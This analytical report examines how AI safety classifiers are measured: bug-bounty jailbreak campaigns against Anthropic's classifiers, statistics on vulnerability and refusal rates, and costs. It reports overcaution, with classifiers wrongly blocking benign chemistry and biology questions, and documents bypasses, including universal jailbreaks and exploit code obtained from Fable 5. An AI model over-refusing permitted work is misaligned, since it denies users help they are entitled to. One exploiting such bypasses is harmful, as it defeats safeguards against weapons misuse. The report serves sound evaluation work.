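| Last generation, two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% |
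| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% |

The paper describes the production-grade system as the most robust of the four. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest, at about a quarter of the previous generation's, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability, so a second would have doubled it.

The intervals treat discoveries as rare, independent events, which follow a Poisson distribution. For a count of 1, the upper end is the average *λ* at which a campaign would turn up one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time:

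e^(−*λ*) (1 + *λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* ≈ 5.57.

The lower end is about 0.025, the average at which a campaign would turn up at least one vulnerability only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries. The same method applied to 13 discoveries in 695,000 queries gives 10.0 to 32.0 per million. Most of the last generation's interval lies inside the production-grade system's interval.

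Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. If the systems were equally vulnerable, the production-grade campaign would find about 3.1 of the 14 on average, given its share of the queries. The chance of it finding one or none would be about 15%. The result suggests that the new system is harder to break but does not establish it.

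The evidence is a little better for the newer designs as a group. Together, the exchange classifier, the cascade and the production-grade system had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the underlying rates were equal, the previous generation would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. All three newer systems read the answer together with the prompt, so this result supports the idea that doing so helps. But nobody planned this grouping in advance, and it mixes campaigns with different rules.

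Larger campaigns would be more conclusive. If a campaign of about 370,000 queries found no high-risk vulnerability, the upper end of its interval would be 10 per million, which is the lower end of the last generation's interval. The production-grade campaign had a little over half that many queries and found a vulnerability.

#### What changed between the campaigns

Both the systems and the guarded models changed, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because earlier results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is reasonable for a separate classifier but less clear for the production-grade system. Its probe reads the internal activations of Sonnet 4.5, so the guarded model is also part of the classifier.

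For the last two campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave contestants the replaced questions with their rubrics, raised the rewards for universal attacks, and cut the rewards for narrower ones. The sample rubrics and larger rewards make success more likely, which could have raised the counts. The smaller rewards could have lowered the counts by discouraging people from submitting an attack that answered six questions, even though such an attack is still a high-risk vulnerability.

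It makes sense, then, to compare campaigns that had the same rules. The first two shared a protocol and the 0.1% calibration. If the last-generation system and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about 25% of the time. The last two campaigns shared the revised protocol. If the cascade and the production-grade system were equally vulnerable, the production-grade system would do at least this well slightly more than half the time, so these counts provide almost no evidence that it resists attack better than the cascade.

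The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, so which users count depends partly on the classifier under test. In the production-grade campaign, contestants sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute. At that pace, some were probably using software, and automating weak attempts lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer. Several discoveries may also come from one skilled person or one technique, in which case they are not independent and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

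The paper's other measures depend even more on how long people attacked. The production-grade system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours, but it had only one discovery. The minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even when the systems are equally hard to break.

The counts of universal jailbreaks are also suggestive. In the last-generation campaign, four attacks succeeded on all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, after 100 hours. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the production-grade system. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero for the cascade therefore reflects who took part and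 what tools they had, and the same could be true of the zero for the production-grade system.

### How much of the fall in refusals came from the new design

Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% for the 2025 chemical-weapons version to 0.05% for the 2026 system, but the two figures use different units. The first came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The second is a rate per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each conversation had five, a refusal rate of 0.073% per query would add up to as much as 0.37% per conversation, nearly the same as the older figure. This only illustrates how much the unit could matter, because Sharma and colleagues don't give the average number of queries per conversation.

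The comparison table in the 2026 paper starts at 0.073%, the rate for Anthropic's newer implementation of the two-classifier design. The fall from there to 0.050% is about 32%, compared with 87% from the 2025 system's rate. Taken at face value, the published figures put about 93% of the total drop (0.307 of 0.33 percentage points) between the 2025 system and the 2026 version of the same basic design, before Anthropic added the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe.

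The threshold may explain part of the earlier drop. The limits in 2025 were 0.5 added points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5% on single-turn prompts. In 2026, the two-classifier system was allowed only 0.1%. A tighter limit lets more attacks through unless the classifier has also improved. The tighter limit, better attackers, or both might explain the four universal jailbreaks of that system in 2026.

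Refusal rates in the table did not fall at every step. The production-grade system refused 0.050% of traffic, more than the exchange classifier's 0.038% and the cascade's 0.036%. Its clearest advantage over those two is that it uses much less compute. The differences in refusals are small, at most 14 queries in 100,000, and may partly reflect different traffic. An appendix says all four rates come from the first week after deployment, but the main text gives a month of shadow deployment for the production-grade system.

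A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, is practical for most products, and contestants spent over 1,700 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak. But the figures don't show that Anthropic cut refusals by 87% without weakening security, because nobody measured the 2025 and 2026 systems under the same conditions.

### When the product is stricter than the contest

In the cases so far, the contest had the stricter setting, but a developer may also choose a stricter setting for a product than for an earlier test. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for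 launch".

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers strict. *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026 as the company prepared to restore access to the model after a suspension, explains that the classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as some searches for software vulnerabilities. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

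Anthropic gave two main reasons for the larger margin. It makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, and it let the company release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for more precise classifiers. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off for the model's biology classifier.

The margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can achieve. Suppose, in another invented example, that harmful requests normally score 2.5 or more and the developer sets the threshold at 1.5. An attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 0.8. Requests that would have scored between 1.5 and 2.3 now get through, but these are all in the margin. The classifier still blocks harmful requests, because they score at least 1.7. If the threshold were 2.5, the same wording would let through harmful requests that normally score up to 3.3.

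For the same reason, a successful bypass of a product with a large margin may be less serious than it sounds. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic classed this as an intrusion into the margin. It reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but outsiders with access to the same models could check the result. A contest against such a product should therefore record what each successful attack obtained, because a count of bypasses would not distinguish harmless answers from dangerous ones.

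A developer with a good fallback model can justify a stricter threshold than one whose product refuses outright, because the user loses some quality but still gets a reply. If an outright refusal has a weight of 100 in the earlier calculation and a fallback has a weight of 10, switching from refusal to fallback lowers the best threshold from about 3.0 to 2.3 and raises detection from 49% to 77% with the same classifier.

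Fable 5's refusal rate at launch was up to 5% of sessions, and the 2026 production-grade system's was 0.05% of queries. The hundredfold gap doesn't measure how much stricter Fable 5 was, because a session can contain many queries and the two systems had different rules. Fable 5's classifiers also covered cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and this broader coverage accounts for much of the difference. Broader rules and a lower threshold both block more harmless requests, but broader rules may add little protection against the most harmful requests. A refusal rate alone can't show whether a developer has chosen broader rules or a lower threshold.

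Anthropic tested the strict version before launch in a bug bounty on its cyber safeguards. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

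Anthropic later loosened the cyber safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 announcement of the next version, told users of its coding tool Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. Some of that reduction came from a rule change that lets customers use the model to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. The June bounty results don't apply to requests that are now allowed, because the classifier no longer tries to block them.

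The June result applies to the requests that Fable 5.1 still blocks only if the newer classifier separates them from permitted work at least as well as the old one did. Anthropic commissioned new tests from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, so it is a different claim from the June result that there was no universal jailbreak.

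## Measure over-refusal on harmless chemistry and biology questions

A product can have a very low refusal rate averaged over all traffic and still be close to useless for chemists, biologists and clinicians. Most customers rarely ask about toxins, pathogens or reaction conditions, so a classifier for chemical and biological weapons seldom affects them. The people it wrongly refuses mostly study or work in those subjects, and they send only a small part of the traffic.

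### The 19 refusals behind the 0.38% figure

The 0.38% figure for Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers comes from about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues drew these conversations at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai.

Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean that the classifiers had no effect on refusals. Significance depends on whether both systems handled the same conversations. If each system had its own sample of 5,000, a rise of 19 refusals would be significant at the 5% level only if Claude alone refused fewer than about 38. However, the paper describes a single sample, and adding a classifier can only add refusals. If both systems handled the same conversations, the classifiers blocked about 19 that Claude would have answered, and the remaining uncertainty is how well the sample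 represents other traffic. Treating the 19 as a Poisson count gives a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points for the increase in the refusal rate.

The average also doesn't show whose conversations were refused. Suppose 2% of the sample, or 100 conversations, concerned chemistry or biology. If all 19 extra refusals were among them, the classifiers would have refused 19% of those conversations and none of the others, and the average would still be 0.38%.

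The same calculation gives a ceiling for any subject:

highest possible refusal rate in a subject = overall refusal rate / the subject's share of traffic.

Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries. If all of those refusals were in a subject that made up 2% of queries, the system refused 2.5% of the queries in that subject. If they were all in a specialism that made up 0.2% of queries, as toxicology might, it refused 25%. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Measuring them requires testing on the subject itself.

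### Refusals by subject

Sharma and colleagues ran such tests for chemistry and reported the results in their appendices. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on many school and university subjects, and GPQA is a collection of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.

| Test set | Result with the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
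| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, besides the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% false positives |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% false positives |

To build the WildChat set, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select conversations it rated at least 99% likely to be about chemistry, then drew 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn examples from them. The classifiers nearly doubled refusals in this set, and the increase was about nine times the increase in ordinary traffic.

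Some of these blocks may have been correct. Sharma and colleagues describe the queries as benign, but the filter in their appendix selected queries only for being about chemistry. Its list of topics includes buying chemicals and storing dangerous ones.

The 3.4% block rate also provides a check on the 19% illustration. If chemistry conversations on Claude.ai were blocked at the same rate and made up 2% of traffic, they would account for only three or four of the 19 extra refusals. To account for all 19, they would have to make up about 11% of traffic. Either people discuss chemistry on Claude.ai more than the illustration assumes, or the classifiers often blocked something else. The classifiers probably blocked some conversations outside chemistry, because the team also trained the input classifier to stop attempts to teach Claude a cipher or communicate in code, whatever the subject. It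 could therefore have blocked harmless word puzzles.

The GPQA result is the most worrying for professionals. The classifiers wrongly blocked about one in four of these questions, 17 times the rate for MMLU. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers may be too weak at advanced chemistry to judge it accurately. If so, the more expert a question is, the more likely they are to block it by mistake. Exam questions differ from a chemist's daily work, but they probably resemble it more than casual chats do.

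None of the limits the team used to set the thresholds was specific to chemistry, so the system met them all even though it refused a quarter of graduate-level questions.

Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on both exams, which supports the team's explanation. But the comparison held robustness at 20%, far below the finished system's, so it doesn't show how much a larger classifier would help in a product.

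#### Teaching a classifier what to allow

Developers can also reduce these errors through the constitution's harmless list. Sharma and colleagues divided the list into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, which a chemical-weapons classifier should ignore. They retrained the classifiers without each group in turn. Removing any group made the classifiers perform worse, especially the output classifier, and no group had the largest effect on both the input and output classifiers.

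Examples of permitted content probably help a classifier catch attacks because they reduce false positives, which lets it use a lower threshold within the same false-positive limit.

In preliminary experiments, the team looked for harmless topics that one version of the classifier tended to refuse, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false positives. This method works only if someone notices the errors. A developer that looks only at the average refusal rate may never learn that the list needs a category for polymer chemistry, for example.

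The starting model also affects the errors. The team got the best results from a model that had only been pretrained, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Models with safety training did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader idea of harm. Such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, although the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

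#### The 2026 probe

Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem in Anthropic's newer design. Their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with, but they give no figure.

A mistaken first-stage flag is less serious in a cascade because it only leads to a second check. In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

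But the probe also contributes 55% of the combined score that decides whether to block. If it scores a harmless science exchange too high, the separate classifier has to score that exchange low enough to prevent a block. Harmless scientific requests could therefore be overrepresented among the 0.05%, and a chemist would need a breakdown by subject to know how often the system would refuse their requests.

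Random sampling is an inefficient way to get that breakdown. To measure a refusal rate near 3% to within one percentage point, a developer needs about 1,100 harmless questions on the subject. If the subject makes up 2% of traffic, the developer would have to draw about 56,000 random conversations to find that many. Collecting questions on the subject directly, as Sharma and colleagues did, is much more efficient, and the developer can then report results for everyday, graduate and professional questions separately.

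### Queries, conversations, sessions and users

A refusal rate also depends on what the developer counts. The invented figures below describe one week in which a classifier wrongly blocks 50 queries.

| Unit | Total | With at least one wrongful block | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |
| Conversations | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Sessions | 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% |
| Users | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
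| Biologists among the users | 60 | 25 | 42% |

All five rates come from the same classifier and the same 50 mistakes, so a developer that wants to look permissive could report 0.05% and a critic could report 42%.

Nobody can convert one rate into another without knowing how the blocks cluster. Each user in the example sends 50 queries on average. If every query had the same independent 0.05% chance of a wrongful block, about 2.5% of users would meet one:

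1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50 ≈ 0.025.

The true share of users affected in the example is 1.5% because the same people are blocked repeatedly. When blocks are concentrated on fewer people, that share falls, but the product gets worse for each person affected.

Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 is measured per session, and a session can be a two-minute chat or an afternoon in which an AI agent sends hundreds of requests. In a long session, one wrongful block can interrupt hours of work, so the same rate of wrongly blocked sessions can mean quite different amounts of disrupted work.

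The most useful figure for judging whether a product suits a laboratory is the share of users in the laboratory's field who have at least one harmless question blocked in a normal week. To calculate this, the developer needs to know which users work in that field. A panel of volunteer scientists could provide a rough estimate without profiling every customer.

### Why some flags are correct

Some of the 0.05% of queries that the 2026 system flagged may have been attempts to get harmful information. If a fifth of the flagged queries were harmful, the system would have wrongly blocked 0.04% of all queries.

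Reviewers have to read a sample of flagged queries and compare each with the classifier's written rules to separate errors from correct flags. In biology, even an expert may be unable to tell whether a flag was correct. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that Anthropic's biology classifiers flagged in May 2026. A user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

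Such research can have a legitimate scientific purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes a similarly cautious statement that the scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A reviewer who judged by intent could not decide whether the flag was correct, but one who judged by rules that restrict this kind of research would call it correct.

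An error rate should be reported with the rules reviewers used to judge the flags and the number of cases they could not settle. If reviewers read 200 flags and judge 120 wrong, 40 correct and 40 unclear, the share of wrong flags is between 60% and 80%. Reporting only the 60% would treat every unclear flag as correct, which favours the developer.

The flag rate in live use can also differ from the rate in a shadow deployment. In shadow mode, nobody sees a refusal, so a conversation can continue after a flag and be flagged again. In a live product, the user may give up after one refusal, which lowers the number of flags, or reword the question several times, which raises it. Scientists who learn that a product refuses their questions may stop asking them, which lowers the refusal rate even though the classifier has not improved.

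### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of how a low overall trigger rate can hide a high rate in one field. When it launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time), yet the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. A biologist could therefore pay for Fable 5 and get nearly all their answers from Opus, while the average customer rarely noticed.

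Anthropic warned in the launch announcement that the classifiers would sometimes flag benign requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch. The same question later got a normal response. One question repeated on different days isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic had adjusted the classifier or the classifier was inconsistent.

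Outside testers found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers two organisations that tried to score Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back for about 8% of the tasks in its ten-test index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The 8% is a share of test tasks and the "fewer than 5%" is a share of customers' sessions, so the two figures are compatible. An index with many science questions should produce more fallbacks than ordinary use. The Vals AI result is more useful to a biologist because it gives a rate for biology.

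The two evaluators also treated fallbacks differently. Artificial Analysis kept the weaker model's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is closer to what people see in the Claude apps, where fallback is automatic. The score that counts refusals as failures is more useful to developers who haven't turned fallback on, because their customers get no answer when the model refuses.

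Measurements like these are possible only if the switch is visible. Anthropic initially planned to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier AI models. According to Understanding AI, critics objected that this would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, and Anthropic changed to a visible fallback within two days of launch. The dispute concerned AI research, but hidden restrictions in biology would cause the same problem, because testers who saw worse answers could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a classifier had intervened.

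### The August update

Anthropic retrained the biology classifier over the following weeks and announced the result on 7 August 2026. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic said users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or biology they were studying, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

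According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier took effect on 6 August on Claude, its apps and Anthropic's developer platform, and was to reach Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and other cloud services later. In the meantime, two customers using the same model could be subject to different biology classifiers, so testers had to record the platform as well as the date.

#### What an 85% fall can mean

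The 85% figure measures the overall drop in biology fallbacks, so how much a particular user benefits depends on which fallbacks disappeared. Suppose that, before the update, customers sent 1,000 biology requests and all of them fell back. Of these, 850 were health and school questions and 150 came from professional researchers. If the new classifier allows the 850 but still blocks the 150, biology fallbacks fall by 85%, but the researchers see no improvement.

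Anthropic's description of the update suggests that the real result was closer to this. Fable 5 still falls back to Opus (by then Opus 5) for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the help page also lists drug design. Anthropic acknowledges that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Most of these remaining blocks are intended, but the safety margin also causes some mistaken blocks.

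It is less clear how the restrictions affect clinicians. Anthropic promised them more help, but toxicology is on the list of restricted subjects, and a doctor treating a poisoned patient has to ask about it. A test for this group would include questions on overdoses, venom and antidotes, with results reported separately from those for questions about blood tests and symptoms.

Leong writes that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions "entirely", but according to the help page, the checks are meant to catch "a large fraction" of them. Some therefore get through, either because Anthropic permits them or because the classifier misses them.

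The 85% is also not the fall in all fallbacks, because Fable 5 has classifiers for other subjects. If nothing else changes,

fall in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of fallbacks before the update.

In an app where biology caused 80% of fallbacks, total fallbacks would fall by 68%. On a developer platform where biology caused 10% and cybersecurity caused most of the rest, they would fall by 8.5%, so a company that uses Fable 5 for programming might hardly notice the update. Both shares are invented, but the difference between consumer and developer products could easily be this large.

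#### Whether detection held

A fall in refusals is an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate for either version, so readers cannot tell whether more harmful requests now get through.

The announcement mentions that outside experts commented on the changes to the constitution, but it describes no outside test of the retrained classifier. Reviewing the rules can reveal a harmful topic that the developer has mistakenly permitted, but not whether the classifier fails to recognise a forbidden topic when a user describes it in unusual words.

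Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible, because retraining with detailed exemptions reduced false positives in 2025. But the company also moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, which would reduce fallbacks even without a better classifier. The 85% figure could reflect either change or both. Separating their effects would require running the old and new classifiers on the same harmless questions and the same attacks, then publishing both sets of results.

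Researchers in Anthropic's ongoing biology bounty may have attacked the new classifier, but their non-disclosure agreement covers the results. For now, the evidence that detection did not get worse is Anthropic's own statement.

### The argument over blocking biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strict safeguards mainly because of what the model can do without them. In the company's tests, the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biology tasks and could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

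The company also argues that the purpose of a request is often unclear. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that allows ambiguous requests from scientists will also allow them from people posing as scientists.

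For researchers, the same examples are an argument against blocking. If vaccine work and weapons work overlap so much, a classifier that stops one will stop much of the other, and some treatments will arrive later or never. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained of harmless requests triggering the safeguards and of sessions stopping mid-task. The over-blocking also became a running joke, and after the update one person quipped that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke doesn't measure how often over-blocking happened, but complaints like these show that customers noticed it even though the average was low.

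Blocking requests on one model may also be less effective than it seems, because a determined user can try another. When Claude refused the chikungunya request, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This weakens the case for blocking help that other models give equally well, but it doesn't address Anthropic's main point, which is about help that only the most capable models can give.

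Another reason Anthropic blocked simple questions was that refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole release of Fable 5 by weeks or months. Explaining what a protein is wouldn't bring anyone closer to a weapon, but nobody needs Fable 5 for that. People in other fields got the model sooner, while biology users had harmless questions blocked. How reasonable that was depends largely on how good the fallback was. Opus can explain proteins well but may be less help with a difficult research problem.

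Anthropic has commercial reasons to reduce these refusals. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans its own drug programmes. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said the task is to improve models for medicine while deploying them in ways that limit the risk. The article also notes some scepticism about Anthropic's disclosures of possible weapons research. Outside tests could show whether commercial pressure has weakened the safeguards and whether caution has made them stricter than necessary.

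### Trusted access for life scientists

A classifier that processes only the text of a request cannot always distinguish a vaccine researcher from an impostor. With trusted access, the developer also has evidence such as the user's employer and planned work, and can apply looser safeguards to people it has checked.

Anthropic has two such routes. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic based Fable on Mythos. In September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a second programme, developed with the US government, that will give scientists access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. Enrolment had not yet opened.

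The announcement reported a reduction in false positives for cybersecurity but gave no comparable figure for biology. The help page lists the same biology restrictions for Fable 5 and 5.1. For professional research, Anthropic therefore appears to be relying more on verification than on a looser classifier for everyone.

OpenAI also has a separate tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, that lets vetted organisations use its main models for legitimate life science work. Applicants have to provide information about their organisation and what they intend to do.

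For more specialised work, OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, which it introduced as a research preview in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model left the preview on 11 September and is now available to eligible organisations worldwide. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, in which OpenAI pays the access costs for selected developers and government partners working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

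| Programme | Who can apply or take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 programme | Scientists, once enrolment opens | Advanced biology abilities |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's main models for life science work |
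| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, including some US academic labs | A specialised life science model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for access |

These programmes don't help everyone the classifiers wrongly block. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, and that the separate academic plan is for labs at US universities. Buying a subscription doesn't automatically give access. A student, an independent researcher or a doctor in a small practice may have a good reason to ask a question but no suitable way to get access. A developer could measure this gap by reporting how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait.

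Trusted access can also make the ordinary product's refusal rate look better without any change to the classifier. In the earlier invented example, the classifier wrongly blocked 30 of 2,000 users, and 25 of the 30 were biologists. If all 60 biologists moved to a trusted programme, the ordinary product would have 5 affected users out of 1,940, and its rate would fall from 1.5% to about 0.26%. The biologists would be better off if the programme served them well, but the rate would fall by the same amount if they left for a competitor instead.

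A product with trusted access has at least two production configurations, and a challenge result or refusal rate measured on one doesn't apply to the other. If contestants attack the ordinary version and find no universal jailbreak, that doesn't show how well the trusted version's looser safeguards would hold up against someone who has stolen a verified account or obtained one under false pretences.

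## Count the cost of running the classifiers

A contest lasts days or weeks and involves relatively few queries, so a developer can use a classifier that would be too expensive for a product. If a classifier cost one cent per query, checking the roughly 198,000 queries that contestants sent to Anthropic's 2026 production-grade system would cost about $2,000, far less than the top prize. For a product with 100 million queries a day, the same classifier would cost $1 million a day.

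Using smaller classifiers to save computation can weaken security, because they may miss attacks that larger ones would catch. Anthropic switched from Sonnet-based classifiers to ones built from the smaller Haiku partly to save computation.

Developers usually report running costs as inference overhead, the extra compute the safeguards use relative to a baseline. The baseline varies between publications, so the same percentage can describe very different amounts of compute.

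### How Anthropic arrived at 23.7%

The 23.7% overhead of the 2025 chemical-weapons version is an estimate based on token prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from Claude.ai, where inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and outputs averaged 607. The input classifier processes the whole input and generates a single token as its verdict. The output classifier processes the answer but generates no tokens, because an added scoring layer produces its score.

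The paper doesn't list the prices, but Anthropic's public prices in early 2025 reproduce the result closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 and $4. For 1,000 average exchanges, this gives

guarded model = 19.323 × $3 + 0.607 × $15 ≈ $67.08

classifiers = (19.323 + 0.607) × $0.80 + 0.001 × $4 ≈ $15.95

overhead = 15.95 / 67.08 ≈ 23.8%.

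Anthropic did not publish the overhead of the 2024 prototype, but the same calculation with Sonnet's prices for the classifiers gives about 89%. The prototype, which withstood the bounty, would therefore have nearly doubled the cost of serving Claude.ai.

About 97% of the classifier cost in this estimate comes from reading the input, so the overhead depends heavily on how customers use the product. For a 500-token question with a 500-token answer, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because the guarded model's more expensive output tokens make up most of the bill. The 23.7% applies to Claude.ai's mix of long inputs and short answers and may not hold for a product with different traffic.

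Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the instructions wrapped around each request were cached, so their estimate excludes the cost of processing them again every time. For simplicity, they calculated the output classifier's cost as if it read each finished answer once, although the real one scores the answer as it is generated. Token prices also include a profit margin, which may differ between Sonnet and Haiku.

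The figure doesn't include latency, the delay users experience if the system waits for the classifiers to finish before showing an answer. Contestants with a prize to win will put up with a delay that might annoy customers. It also leaves out the engineering work of producing training data, retraining the classifiers and keeping them running.

### What a smaller classifier gives up

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same training data and settings. At a fixed false-positive rate, the larger classifiers caught more attacks. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack that were missing from their training data. This matters for a product because attackers will keep inventing new methods.

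If a developer tests a large classifier in a contest and then releases a smaller one trained in the same way, the product will probably be easier to break. But developers often improve the training at the same time. Anthropic's improved CBRN classifier used the smaller Haiku model and still did better than the Sonnet-based prototype on replayed attacks. More training data and more varied rewritings of it also raised detection, and these require extra computation once, during training, instead of on every request.

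Specialised training can also make up for size. In the automated tests, the Haiku classifiers trained on Anthropic's constitution outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which relied on prompting alone, even when its prompt included 32 worked examples. A reader therefore can't rank two classifiers by cost alone.

Simplifying streaming can also make a classifier less accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that both classifiers were more accurate when they output their verdict as a token than when an added layer produced a score. The team still used the scoring layer for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. A contest that checked only finished answers could use the more accurate design, but the result wouldn't apply to a product that shows answers as the model writes them.

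### The cost of a cascade

Anthropic's exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the two-classifier system before it, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *e* the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, then

average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

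In the team's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's cost set at 1, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the cascade's total compute, which matches the share in the paper. The cascade uses less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. But it would still use a third of that compute even if the first stage escalated nothing, so further savings required a first stage that used much less compute.

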